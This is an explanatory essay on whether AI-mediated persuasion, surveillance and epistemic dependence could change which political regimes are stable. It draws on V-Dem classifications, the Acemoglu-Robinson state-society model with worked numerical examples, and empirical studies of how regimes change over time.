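# Could AI-mediated information change which political regimes are stable?

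## The question and the terms it needs

A political regime is the set of rules and practices that determine who governs a country and how others can remove them. Some regimes last for generations and others change within a few years. Hungary went from liberal democracy to autocracy between 2010 and 2018, and in April 2026 its voters voted out the government that had made that change. Explanations of such changes usually start from income, war, institutions or the behaviour of elites. Another possible explanation is information, meaning what citizens know about their rulers, what rulers know about citizens, and what each side expects the other to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, sort and analyse some of that information, so it is reasonable to ask whether they could help some kinds of regime to last and cause others to fail.

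People asked a similar question about the internet. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, recounts how hopes in the early 2000s for a "liberation technology" gave way, after the failed transitions of the Arab Spring, to research on how autocrats use digital tools to watch, repress and manipulate people.

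### Four types of regime

The usual measure of regime type comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks more than 4,000 experts to rate countries on elections, courts, media and civil liberties. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) used those ratings to sort countries into four types. The examples below follow the latest classification, in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the world at the end of 2025.

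| Regime type | What defines it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | Citizens cannot choose the chief executive or the legislature in multiparty elections, or the elections involve no real competition | China, Saudi Arabia, Belarus |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but irregularities or limits on parties, speech and association shield the government from a fair risk of losing | Russia, India, Türkiye |
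| Electoral democracy | Multiparty elections are free and fair, and citizens have adequate freedom of speech and association | Brazil, Poland, the United States |
| Liberal democracy | In addition, courts and the legislature constrain the executive, and the law protects individual liberties and treats citizens equally | Denmark, Japan, Costa Rica |

The boundary between the two middle types separates autocracy from democracy. Lührmann and colleagues classify a country as a democracy only if it scores above 2 on 0-to-4 scales for both multiparty elections and free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators, so strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. The classification includes the separate election tests because a country could otherwise pass the index threshold while lacking something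 essential.

Any such line is somewhat arbitrary. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* gives the example of Zambia. An earlier version of the data classified it as an electoral autocracy from 1994 to 2004, with an index score of 0.49, and as an electoral democracy from 2005 to 2007, although its institutions had barely changed. This matters for any claim about stability, because a country that drifts across a threshold and back will appear to have changed regime twice. V-Dem now marks countries near a boundary as "grey zone" cases. The labels can also hide major exclusions, since Switzerland counts as a liberal democracy from 1849, more than a century before its women could vote.

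### How democracies decline and end

Democratic backsliding is a decline in the quality of democracy in a country that starts as a democracy, whether or not the country becomes an autocracy. Greece, for example, has backslid but remains an electoral democracy. According to Nord and colleagues, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis weakened the rule of law and attacked media freedom, and the country lost its status as a liberal democracy soon after the decline began in 2020. The decline seems to have paused.

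A democratic breakdown occurs when a democracy becomes an autocracy, as happened recently in Georgia. The country democratized until 2016 and then began to reverse, gradually at first. Irregularities and the silencing of media and opposition marred its 2024 election, and V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy.

*Which Democracies Will Last?* (Milan Svolik, 2014) separates democratic breakdowns caused by military coups from those caused by incumbent takeovers, in which an elected government removes the limits on its own power. Hungary is the standard case of a takeover. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won office in 2010. Fidesz then gradually removed checks on the executive, interfered with elections and restricted the press, and from 2018 V-Dem counted the country as an electoral autocracy.

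A takeover need not last, though. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes how Péter Magyar's new Tisza party decisively defeated Orbán after he had spent sixteen years in power. Orbán's party, Fidesz, had used a two-thirds majority in parliament to build a patronage system meant to outlast its time in office. Tisza also won a supermajority and is using it to dismantle that system, which Carothers expects to take a long time.

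A coup is quicker than a takeover by the incumbent and comes from elsewhere in the state. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* uses the definition that most scholars take from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. In a coup, elites inside the existing power structure try to remove the incumbent executive completely. Niger's army did this in 2023, and the junta has since suppressed the opposition and postponed elections. South Korea's crisis of December 2024 was not a coup under this definition, because President Yoon Suk Yeol was the incumbent when he declared martial law. It was closer to a failed attempt at a takeover in one night.

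The distinction matters because an elected leader who dismantles checks on their power over eight years depends much more on what voters hear and believe than a general planning a coup does. The leader has to keep winning elections, or at least appear to, while the general mainly has to worry about what other officers will do.

### AI-mediated information

AI-mediated information is political information that AI systems write, select, summarise, collect or analyse as it passes between citizens and rulers. Examples include campaign messages drafted by a language model, news feeds ranked by a recommendation algorithm, and police databases that match faces to names. The term excludes AI used in factories or on the battlefield, which may affect regimes in other ways.

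Such information could bear on a regime through three channels.

**Persuasion** here means using AI to change what people believe or how they vote. A party, government, company or foreign state may do this through advertisements, fake videos, crowds of automated accounts or conversations with a chatbot. AI can make each message cheaper and tailor it to the recipient. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* calls this tailoring "automated hyper-personalization", meaning that a system uses data about a person or group to make predictions, recommendations or content specific to them.

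In **surveillance**, information travels from citizens to those who hold power. AI systems search camera footage, messages and other records that people would otherwise have to review, and pick out individuals or groups of interest. A government can use the results to arrest organisers before a protest, or to find out which grievances are spreading and respond to them. Democracies do some of this too, for instance by continuously monitoring public opinion.

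**Epistemic dependence** means relying on a source for beliefs that one cannot or does not check independently. Someone who asks a chatbot how a party's tax plan would affect their household, and votes on the answer without checking it, depends on the chatbot in this way. This is true even if nobody is trying to persuade them, and the answer may well be correct. People have always depended on newspapers, teachers and friends like this. The dependence of very many citizens on a few systems could be new, and it would mean that one error, or one decision by an owner or a government, reaches all of them.

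In practice the channels overlap. Surveillance data can make persuasion more precise, and a person who relies on a chatbot for political facts may be easier to persuade through it. The channels are still worth considering separately, because even if evidence showed that AI-written messages change few votes, AI could still help police find dissidents faster.

### Attractors and basins

Calling a regime stable means more than that it has lasted, since it may have lasted because nothing tested it. A more useful idea comes from dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. An attractor is a state to which a system returns after small disturbances, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system moves towards it. The usual picture is a marble on a surface with two hollows and a ridge between them. After a small push the marble rolls back into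 its hollow, but a push that carries it over the ridge sends it into the other hollow, where it stays even after the pushing stops.

Suppose a president bans a critical newspaper. In one country, a court lifts the ban, other papers report the affair, and voters punish the president's party at the next election. A few years later, the country is about as democratic as it was before. In another country, the judges already take orders from the president, and nobody lifts the ban. The remaining papers become more careful, the opposition finds it harder to reach voters, and the next restriction meets less resistance than the first. The same act that only briefly disturbed the first country has moved the second towards autocracy. If regimes behave like this, the first country lies well inside the basin of democracy, and the second has left it or is near the edge.

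In this picture, AI might affect regimes in two ways. It might push countries harder or more often, say by flooding an election with forgeries, while leaving the surface unchanged. Or it might reshape the surface, so that a push from which a democracy used to recover now carries it into autocracy, or a protest that an autocracy used to survive now carries it into democracy. Only the second would change which regimes are stable, though the first would still alter the transition rate, the yearly probability that a regime of one type changes into another. Whether real regimes have attractors is an empirical question.

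### The argument

The case that AI could change which regimes are stable has five premises, though few writers spell them all out.

1. Regimes fall into self-reinforcing types.
2. Information flows help to sustain those types.
3. AI changes those flows substantially.
4. The changes favour one type on balance and do not cancel out.
5. The effect is large beside other causes of regime change.

Conclusion: AI shifts which regimes are stable.

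Each premise can fail by itself. The first is false if countries drift freely along a scale from more to less democratic, because then there are no types to favour. The second is false if types exist but rest on money, armies and party organisation, with information making little difference. The third is about degree, since a chatbot that repeats what voters already read in the press would change little. The fourth needs a net effect, because a tool that helps a government find dissidents and helps dissidents organise just as much may leave the balance where it was. The fifth is needed because a real effect in one direction could still be too small to notice next to a recession or a war.

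The five premises don't determine which type of regime gains. Someone could accept all five and think that AI will strengthen democracies, though most people who accept the conclusion fear that AI will weaken them.

### Who holds the conclusion, and who disputes it

One of the clearest statements comes from *Can democracy survive AI?*, a Project Syndicate essay by Ian Bremmer (2025), founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group. Two decades earlier, he had drawn a "J-curve" relating a country's openness to its stability. Consolidated autocracies, at the left end, are stable because they are closed, while mature democracies, at the right end, are stable because they are open. Countries in between sit at the bottom of the J and are the most likely to break down under stress.

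The essay's new claim is that technology changes the shape of this curve. Bremmer argues that the early internet favoured citizens and open systems by spreading information widely, but that network effects, digital surveillance and algorithms that steer behaviour later favoured whoever held the largest datasets. He expects AI to first flatten the J into a shallow U, as very closed and very open societies both become more fragile. Later, as the technology improves and a few actors consolidate control over the best models, he expects the curve to become an inverted J, with the stable slope on the closed side.

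The first stage would not satisfy the fourth premise, because both ends of the curve lose stability. Only the second stage favours one type of regime. That stage depends on who controls the models. Bremmer thinks decentralised open-source AI could prevent it, though he grants that open models might also make harmful capabilities more widely available. He adds that earlier technologies, from the printing press to broadcasting, unsettled politics until new institutions restored a balance. The essay argues from examples and offers no measurements. It cites Hungary as an example of closed systems gaining ground, but Hungarian voters removed Orbán eight months after the essay appeared.

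*AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives a different argument for a related worry. It predicts that AI may speed up the concentration of wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left, and that economic trends in media and technology will further weaken trustworthy sources of information. A country could then still hold elections, but they would have less and less influence over how it is governed.

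The fullest statement of both sides is by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 preprint whose 23 authors include political scientists, computer scientists and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the article in October 2025. They sort the possible effects into three classes and argue that each class of danger has matching opportunities:

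- Epistemic impacts concern citizens' ability to make informed choices. Language models could spread falsehoods and mass-produce persuasion, but they could also check facts, explain policies and help opponents to find common ground.
- Material impacts concern the machinery of democracy. AI could overwhelm electoral processes or unfairly disenfranchise voters. It could also help officials to use data better and tell citizens what their rights are.
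- Foundational impacts concern the principles underneath, such as accountability and equality. The dangers include surveillance, state oppression and a shift of power and wealth. The hope is that AI could take in the views of very many citizens, in their own words, and give people who feel ignored a way to take part.

The experiments that Summerfield and colleagues review also point both ways. Messages from GPT-3, an early language model, raised American voters' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4 per cent on average, but none of the three studies comparing targeted with untargeted AI messages found a significant difference in their effect on attitudes. Three rounds of conversation with a model cut people's belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20 per cent, and the effect could last two months. That is encouraging, but propagandists might be able to use the same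 kind of conversation. In another study, a model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the perceived quality of the conversation improved. All of these studies used models from 2024 or before, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that newer models may produce different results.

Setting risks beside benefits does not refute the argument, but it makes the fourth premise harder to defend, since someone then has to show which are greater. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* goes further and says that asking whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy overall "misses the point", because the effects differ so much with the political setting. The paper still finds reason to expect that AI will worsen the harm that digital technologies already do to democracy. In an essay for the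 Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argue that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with some independence, "may be cure as well as cause" of democratic weakness, and that the outcome depends on rebuilding institutions now.

A different objection concerns autocracies, which Bremmer expects AI to make harder to destabilize. An essay quoted in MediaPost's *The decline of western civilization optimized* suggests that machine learning may instead mislead their rulers by producing a false appearance of consensus that hides social divisions until it is too late to respond.

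## What it means for a regime to be an attractor

The marble on a surface with two hollows illustrates stability, but explaining what holds a country in place takes a model that names the forces involved. A well-known one, in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022), describes a long contest between the elite that controls a state and the society it governs. In this model, countries with identical underlying conditions can end up very different, depending only on where they start.

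### The contest between state and society

The model has two variables, each between 0 and 1. Society's capacity, x, is people's ability to organise and act together, for instance through parties, protests or strikes. The state's capacity, s, is the elite's ability to tax, administer territory and enforce decisions. Both capacities can benefit everyone, but each side can also use its own against the other.

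The two sides compete for a prize with a constant value of 1. The elite wins if s is at least x + σ, where σ is a random number that represents luck. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the probability density of σ, called h, is symmetric and peaks at zero, so small amounts of luck are more common than large ones and the stronger side usually wins.

Under this assumption, extra capacity changes the result only when a side would otherwise have fallen just short. Such near misses are common when the two sides are about equally strong and rare when one is far ahead. The benefit of one more unit of capacity is therefore h(x − s), and by symmetry it is the same for both sides. A society gains a lot from organising when the state is slightly stronger, but little when the state is overwhelmingly stronger. An overwhelmingly stronger state also has little reason to grow stronger, since it already wins.

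Capacity takes effort to build, and it depreciates by a fixed amount δ per unit of time. Building it is hardest at the beginning. Below a threshold, γₓ for society and γₛ for the state, each unit of investment takes extra effort equal to the distance from the threshold. This extra effort represents the work of getting started. For example, a tax office has to train, pay and post its officers before it collects much, and a national protest movement first needs associations that reach beyond one town.

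Each side invests until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. In the basic version, each generation thinks only about its own contest. The two capacities then change according to these equations:

dx/dt = max{ Iₓ[ h(x − s) − max(γₓ − x, 0) ], 0 } − δ

ds/dt = max{ Iₛ[ h(s − x) − max(γₛ − s, 0) ], 0 } − δ

Iₓ and Iₛ are the inverses of the marginal cost functions, so each converts a benefit into the amount of investment at which marginal cost equals that benefit. The inner "max" is the surcharge below the threshold, and the outer one prevents negative investment. Both capacities must stay between 0 and 1.

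### Three places to end up

Acemoglu and Robinson prove that, under some technical conditions, this system has exactly three stable outcomes:

- In an **inclusive state**, both capacities reach their maximum, (x, s) = (1, 1). The two sides stay close, so both keep investing to avoid falling behind.
- In a **despotic state**, society's capacity falls to zero and the state's settles somewhere between its threshold and 1.
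- In a **weak state**, the state's capacity falls to zero and society's settles between its threshold and 1. An earlier version of the paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, gives social norms against political hierarchy as one reason why a society might start out strong.

Each outcome is an attractor with its own basin. One implication is that the despotic state ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one, because it has no rival to keep up with.

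The paper illustrates the three paths with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. In 1291, three Swiss cantons swore to defend each other and to accept no judge who had bought his office or came from outside. Their assemblies and the local nobility then competed for centuries, and both grew stronger. In Prussia, the ruler won the right to collect taxes himself in 1653, overrode the representative Estates, and had broken their resistance by 1659. In Montenegro, the clans revolted when the prince tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

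The evidence for the claim about capacity is thin. Prussian taxes were about 5 per cent of national income in 1860. Acemoglu and Robinson put the Swiss figure at about 10 per cent, but only federal revenue, at 1.8 per cent, was recorded. They infer the rest from the size of cantonal taxes a century or more later. No one measured x and s around 1600, so the claim that these countries began in different basins relies partly on knowing how they ended up.

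### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any country. Let h = 1 − |x − s|, set both thresholds at 0.4 and depreciation at 0.1, and let the marginal cost be 3 times investment. As long as investment is positive, each side's growth is then

(1 − |x − s| − surcharge) / 3 − 0.1

where the surcharge is 0.4 minus the side's own capacity, or zero above 0.4. The table shows five starting points.

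| Start (x, s) | h | Society's growth | State's growth | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.6 | (0.6 − 0.1)/3 − 0.1 = +0.067 | 0.6/3 − 0.1 = +0.100 | Inclusive (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 0.7) | 0.4 | (0.4 − 0.3)/3 − 0.1 = −0.067 | 0.4/3 − 0.1 = +0.033 | Despotic (0, 0.7) |
| (0.3, 0.95) | 0.35 | (0.35 − 0.1)/3 − 0.1 = −0.017 | 0.35/3 − 0.1 = +0.017 | Despotic (0, 0.7) |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4/3 − 0.1 = +0.033 | (0.4 − 0.3)/3 − 0.1 = −0.067 | Weak (0.7, 0) |
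| (0.7, 0.35) | 0.65 | 0.65/3 − 0.1 = +0.117 | (0.65 − 0.05)/3 − 0.1 = +0.100 | Inclusive (1, 1) |

A country's initial growth rates don't determine where it ends up. From (0.3, 0.7), society passes its threshold of 0.4 after about 1.3 units of time, when the state has reached about 0.82. The surcharge then no longer applies to either side, so both grow at the same rate, about 0.09, until the state reaches its ceiling. Society catches up about six units after the start. The country ends up inclusive, even though the elite would have won the contest 82 per cent of the time at the beginning.

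From (0.1, 0.7), society's capacity falls to zero. The state's capacity rises slightly and then returns to 0.7, where h is 0.3 and investment of 0.3/3 exactly offsets decay. Society can't rebuild because its first unit of capacity would have a cost of 0.4 and a benefit of 0.3. With the state at 0.7, the boundary between the two basins lies near x = 0.25.

Now suppose a new technology adds 0.25 to the state's capacity. A country at (0.3, 0.7) moves to (0.3, 0.95) and becomes despotic. The stronger state discourages society from keeping up, and in the long run the state itself is weaker (0.7) than it would have been without the technology (1). A country at (0.7, 0.1) moves to (0.7, 0.35), out of the weak-state basin and into the inclusive one.

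Acemoglu and Robinson call such effects conditional and use them to explain why war built strong states in some places and not in others. By their account, the Habsburg threat pushed the Swiss cantons into the inclusive basin, the Thirty Years' War pushed Prussia out of it, and wars with the Ottomans were too weak a push to move Montenegro. If this is right, even a single AI technology with a single effect can lead different regimes to different outcomes.

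(The example breaks three of the theorem's technical conditions. Its h has a kink at zero, both sides have equal costs, and the marginal cost of investment starts at zero, whereas the theorem needs it to start above h(1), the benefit when the two sides are as far apart as possible. The outcomes in the table therefore come from solving the equations directly.)

### Limits of the model

The model describes types of state, which are not the same as democracy and autocracy. Acemoglu and Robinson say they do not formally model democratization. They expect democracy to arise mainly in the middle region, because a dominant elite can shut society out and a very weak state can't support working democratic institutions, but they don't derive this from the equations. A country's regime can also change while x and s hardly move. Hungary became an electoral autocracy by 2018, yet its opposition could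 still organise well enough to win a supermajority in 2026. Hungarian society may never have lost much capacity, and the country may never have left the inclusive basin. Or it may have left, and a large push brought it back. We can't tell which from the model without measurements of x and s.

The number of attractors depends on how far ahead people look. Acemoglu and Robinson also solve a version of their model with players who care about the future. All three outcomes remain stable if the players are impatient enough, but if they are sufficiently patient, only the inclusive outcome is stable and every country eventually reaches it. A patient society starting at zero would make the large early investments because the gains would last. At intermediate levels of patience, one of the two lopsided outcomes can disappear while the other remains stable. Acemoglu and Robinson consider impatience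 plausible, since ruling families die out and states disappear in wars. But despotism is an attractor in this model only because the people living under it, or their leaders, don't plan far enough ahead to escape it.

*Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction* (Kavadar, Demirci and Isik, 2026) models the same contest differently, using equations that ecologists use for two competing species. Each side's growth slows as either side gets stronger. The system has one attractor, a balance in which both sides survive. As the competition approaches a critical strength, recovery from a disturbance becomes very slow, and observers might mistake it for a permanent change of regime. But the model has only one attractor partly because the paper restricts the parameters to rule out the case in which either side can eliminate the other.

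Salishev (2025), in *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model*, starts from equations for two armies wearing each other down. The model has a lasting balance only when each side, on the whole, strengthens the other. If either side does net harm to its rival, the balance disappears and one side is eliminated within a finite time. This is nearly the opposite of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which rivalry keeps both sides strong. All three models are internally consistent, so we need evidence about countries to tell whether several regime attractors exist.

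Such evidence is hard to get because x and s are hard to measure. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four language models score twelve countries on both axes for each decade. The resulting paths look sensible. Chile, for example, leaves the balanced region at the 1973 coup and returns after 1990. For society, decade-to-decade changes agreed moderately with V-Dem's ratings in China (a rank correlation of 0.66) and Iran (0.60), and less well in most other countries. For the state, the correlation was close to zero in most countries, partly because the V-Dem measure used for comparison, authority over territory, barely changes once a state is consolidated. The language models had probably seen V-Dem's data in training, so even where their scores agree with V-Dem's, this is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

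The economist Avinash Dixit raises a more basic problem in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (2021), his review of *The Narrow Corridor*, the 2019 book in which Acemoglu and Robinson make the same argument without equations. He argues that "state" and "society" each need to be broken down further, because much happens within them as well as between them. He adds that Acemoglu and Robinson should address cases that contradict their thesis.

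### Five ways a technology could act

Even if its details are wrong, the model helps distinguish five easily confused ways a technology could affect the stability of regimes.

AI-mediated information could push a country across a boundary between basins without moving the basins, as the extra 0.25 of state capacity did at (0.3, 0.7).

AI-mediated information could **move the boundary** while the country stays where it is. Suppose surveillance makes organising harder, so that society's marginal cost rises from 3 to 4 times investment. At (0.3, 0.7), society still grows at first, by 0.025, so the country might look healthy in its first year. But the state grows four times as fast, and the widening gap discourages society. Society's capacity peaks at about 0.32 and then falls to zero.

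It could **make an attractor harder to leave**, either by increasing the distance to the boundary or by speeding up the return. With the original costs, a protest wave that lifts society from 0 to 0.15 in a despotic state fades away. If a second wave of the same size arrives before the first has faded much, society gets past 0.25 and the country escapes. A police force that used AI to break up each wave sooner could therefore keep the regime in place even if it could not stop a single large uprising. Kavadar and colleagues' result is the opposite case, in which a technology slows recovery, so the next shock can arrive before recovery is complete.

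It could **create or remove an attractor**. If society's marginal cost rose above 10 times investment, even the largest possible benefit (h = 1) would add less than 0.1 of new capacity, less than the amount that decays. Society would shrink from every starting point, leaving despotism as the only outcome. This is a much stronger claim than the other four, and in the example society's costs would have to more than triple for it to happen.

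Finally, AI-mediated information could **enlarge random shocks**. Forged videos before an election or sudden leaks might disrupt countries more severely without favouring any side. Countries would then cross the boundaries between basins more often in both directions, and those in small basins would leave them most often. This could produce Bremmer's first stage, in which very open and very closed societies both become more fragile.

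These claims need different evidence. A study showing that AI helped one government win one election would be evidence of a push. Evidence that a boundary had moved would have to show that countries now fail to recover from setbacks they used to survive.

### A simpler version with two states

A much simpler model leaves out capacities and basins and counts only democracies and autocracies. Let a be the breakdown rate, the share of democracies that become autocracies each year, and b the democratization rate, the share of autocracies that become democracies. The share of democracies, D, stops changing when losses equal gains:

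aD = b(1 − D), so D = b / (a + b)

Suppose that each year a democracy has a 1.5 per cent chance of breaking down (a) and an autocracy has a 2.5 per cent chance of democratizing (b). Both rates are invented for illustration, since real rates depend on how one classifies regimes. The long-run share of democracies is then 2.5/4, or 62.5 per cent. If a rises to 2 per cent and b falls to 1.5 per cent, the share becomes 1.5/3.5, or about 43 per cent. With 200 countries, the number of democracies would eventually fall from 125 to about 86, but hardly anyone would notice the changed rates in a given year. In the first year, 2.5 democracies would break down on average and about 1.1 autocracies would democratize, for a net loss of 1.4.

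The fall would also be slow. The gap between the current share and the new long-run share shrinks by a + b, here 3.5 per cent, each year, so half of it closes in about 19 years. If AI changed both rates this much today, and the democratic share started at 62.5 per cent, it would still be a little over half in 2046. A few years of data could neither confirm nor rule out such a change.

The long-run share of democracies depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates doubled, to 3 and 5 per cent, the share would stay at 62.5 per cent while regimes turned over twice as fast. A technology that only makes every regime less secure could therefore leave the share unchanged. If b fell to zero, autocracy would be an absorbing state and the share of democracies would eventually reach zero, however small a was.

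This simplicity limits the formula. It gives a democracy in its first year the same risk as one in its hundredth, and it holds whether or not regimes have attractors. We can use it to work out the effects of a change in the rates, but not the cause.

### Applying the framework to AI

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) is the fullest application of this framework to AI. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The paper uses the language of the book but not the equations. In the book, a free society exists in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

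They warn that AI could make the state too powerful or too weak. It could strengthen the state by making monitoring easier. A model could watch every camera feed continuously, whereas officers now review footage after a crime, and laws that depend on lenient enforcement could become oppressive once every small violation has a consequence. Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. But AI could also spread faster among citizens, companies and criminals than within government. People could use it to hide money, invent identities or organise insurgencies, and the state might lose its ability to govern.

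The model supports their general point that one technology can endanger freedom from either direction. It also supports part of their advice, which is to adopt privacy-enhancing technologies that let people use digital services without exposing their data. If these make it easier for society to organise, they enlarge the inclusive basin and shrink the despotic one. But this advice is also conditional, because adding 0.25 to society's capacity at (0.7, 0.3) would send a country that was heading for an inclusive state towards a weak one instead.

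Bullock and colleagues' warning about established free societies is harder to derive from the model. They call liberal institutions a "meta-stable social equilibrium" that depends on contingent historical and technological conditions. In the model, a mature inclusive state sits at (1, 1), where the state's capacity is already at its maximum, so AI can't raise it. In the worked example, with the state at 1, society would have to fall from 1 to below 0.35 before the country became despotic, while leaving despotism takes a rise of only about 0.25. On these numbers, the inclusive state is harder to leave than the despotic one, and the countries at risk are those still on their way to becoming inclusive.

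One could reply that the ceiling of 1 is just a convenience and that AI might raise it for the state alone. If the state's ceiling rises to 2 while society's stays at 1 and costs don't change, the state grows to 1.7, where more capacity stops being worth its upkeep. Society can still just maintain its capacity at 1. But if AI also halves the state's marginal cost, the state keeps growing until resistance is no longer worth the effort for society, whose capacity then starts to decline. The country ends up despotic, even though it started at (1, 1). So the argument of Bullock and colleagues can work for established democracies, but it must also assume that AI lifts the state above any level society can reach and makes state power cheaper to build relative to society's. They give reasons to expect cheaper monitoring. They don't show that society's capacity would fail to keep pace, and their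 account of citizens using AI to evade the state suggests that it might keep pace.

Dixit's objection applies to the danger from too weak a state. In the model, society is a single player whose strength lets it hold the state to account. A criminal network with capable AI agents weakens the state without helping anyone hold it to account, and a large AI company might compete with both the state and ordinary citizens. The model would need a third player to represent either of them, and it might then no longer produce the same three outcomes.

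## What the record of regime change shows

The record since 1900 contains plenty of evidence that countries tend to keep the kind of regime they have, but less evidence that they return to it after being pushed away, as they would if it were an attractor.

### How far countries move

*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) applies physicists' standard methods for describing how particles spread through a fluid to countries. It uses 25 V-Dem variables on elections, suffrage, association and expression, covering 172 countries from 1900 to 2021, or 12,296 country-years (one country in one year). A diffusion map placed similar country-years close together. Most of them fell along a single curved band, with tightly controlled autocracies at one end and full democracies at the other.

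For every point on the band, they took the countries nearby and measured how far their ratings had moved one, two and three years later. The distances roughly follow a power law:

average squared distance after t years ≈ K × t^α

K measures how far countries move in the first year, and α measures how quickly the squared distance grows over time. If α is 1, countries wander at random, and the squared distance after three years is three times what it was after one. If α is 0.5, it is only 1.7 times as large, either because later moves partly undo earlier ones or because countries pause between moves. If α is 1.5, it is 5.2 times as large, as happens when each move tends to continue the one before.

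Four patterns emerged:

- Full democracies, such as Norway after 1946, had a low K and an α below 1. They changed little, and usually gradually.
- Tightly controlled autocracies, such as Albania from 1945 to 1991, also had an α below 1, but a high K. They stood still for long periods and then changed abruptly.
- Countries in a narrow band next to these autocracies, such as Rwanda from 1978 to 1989, had a high α and a low K. Their steps were small, but they drifted away quickly.
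- Most countries in the broad middle, such as Argentina from 1904 to 1983, moved more or less at random.

Pirker-Díaz and colleagues call the second group electoral autocracies, but Albania did not allow multiparty elections until 1991, so before then it did not fit V-Dem's category of that name. The long stasis they found was mostly in one-party states, and we can't assume it extends to countries like Türkiye.

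They also compared their map with a separate record of armed conflicts since 1946. All the conflicts fell in the central region, and none were among the most stable countries at either end. This is some evidence that the map reflects more than the habits of V-Dem's raters, although the raters also knew about the wars, which could have influenced their ratings.

We would expect an α below 1 if something pulled countries back towards where they started, but also if countries mostly stayed where they were and occasionally jumped, with no such pull.

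### How long countries stay

*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines how long regimes stay roughly the same. The researchers placed each country-year on a plane. One axis runs from autocracy to democracy, and the other describes a trade-off between civil liberties and the ability to run elections. They drew a small circle around each country's position in a given year, counted the years until the country left the circle, and averaged these exit times by region of the plane. The resulting map of exit times differs from one 30-year window to the next.

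| Window | Democratic end | Middle | Autocratic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1930 | Long stays | Long stays, in colonies such as South Africa and monarchies such as Hungary and Japan | No stable zone |
| 1930–1960 | Shorter stays, but still moderately long | Stable zone shrinks as empires and monarchies decline | Slightly longer stays appear |
| 1960–1990 | Long stays | Stable zone gone | Long stays, up to twice those of earlier decades |
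| 1990–2020 | Long stays, but shorter than before | Short stays, down to about a year | Long stays, but shorter than before |

Only the democratic zone lasts throughout. If this picture is right, the set of stable regimes changed within about a century, as one kind disappeared and another formed, well before anyone used AI in politics.

One reason for caution is that Uhlig and colleagues excluded a spell from the average if the country never left its circle. Suppose nine countries leave after two years and a tenth never leaves. The average exit time is then two years, although the tenth country is the best evidence of stability in the group. The exclusion therefore understates stability, especially for the most stable circles.

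It could also distort the comparison over time. The data end in 2021, so an autocracy that has been stable since 1995 drops out, while one that was stable from 1965 until it collapsed in 1990 may count as a stay of 25 years. Some of the recent weakening of the autocratic zone may therefore come from the method, depending on how the time windows treat stays that cross their boundaries.

V-Dem's indices also have a maximum and a minimum, so a country near either end has little room to move further toward it. Some of the stability seen at the two ends would therefore appear even if nothing kept countries there.

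The most serious doubt about attractors comes from Uhlig and colleagues' own simulation, a random walk in which a country waits for a random time, jumps a random distance, and repeats. The waiting times and jumps come from the same distributions wherever the country is, so the simulation has no attractors. Yet it closely reproduces how far real countries moved between 1990 and 2020 and how much they differed from one another, so these statistics can't show whether attractors exist. Only the map of exit times suggests that a country's position matters, and the missing spells affect that map most.

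The waiting times between noticeable changes in a country's ratings, which are usually much smaller than a change of regime, have such a long tail that a few very long spells dominate the average and leave it not well defined. With the exponent that Uhlig and colleagues estimate, a country whose ratings have not changed for τ years has a chance of roughly 1/τ of changing in the next year, or about 10 per cent after ten years and 2 per cent after fifty. So a constant yearly rate, as in the simple two-state formula, is at best an average over young regimes that change often and old ones that rarely do. This pattern could appear even if regimes do not grow stronger with age. If some countries are fragile from the start, they change early, and the countries that remain unchanged after fifty years are those that were solid all along.

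### Which way countries drift

A direct test of attractors would measure the direction of change. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*. For 148 countries from 1992 to 2022, they fitted an equation that splits change into an average tendency and random variation around it. Both parts can depend on a country's level of democracy, inequality and income.

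They found that richer countries tend, on average, to move towards one of two points, one at high democracy and one at low. Between these points, the tendency is weak and the variation is large. This closely matches the picture of two hollows and a ridge. At low and intermediate incomes, however, they found only one such point, at a moderate level of democracy with fairly high inequality.

So the two-hollow picture may be true only of rich countries. Few rich countries are autocracies, so a handful of cases must determine what the model finds at the low end. The single meeting point among poorer countries may partly reflect errors in the ratings. If a country is mistakenly rated too high one year, its rating will tend to fall the next, and errors like this make countries appear to drift towards the middle. They would be less likely to produce two separate meeting points.

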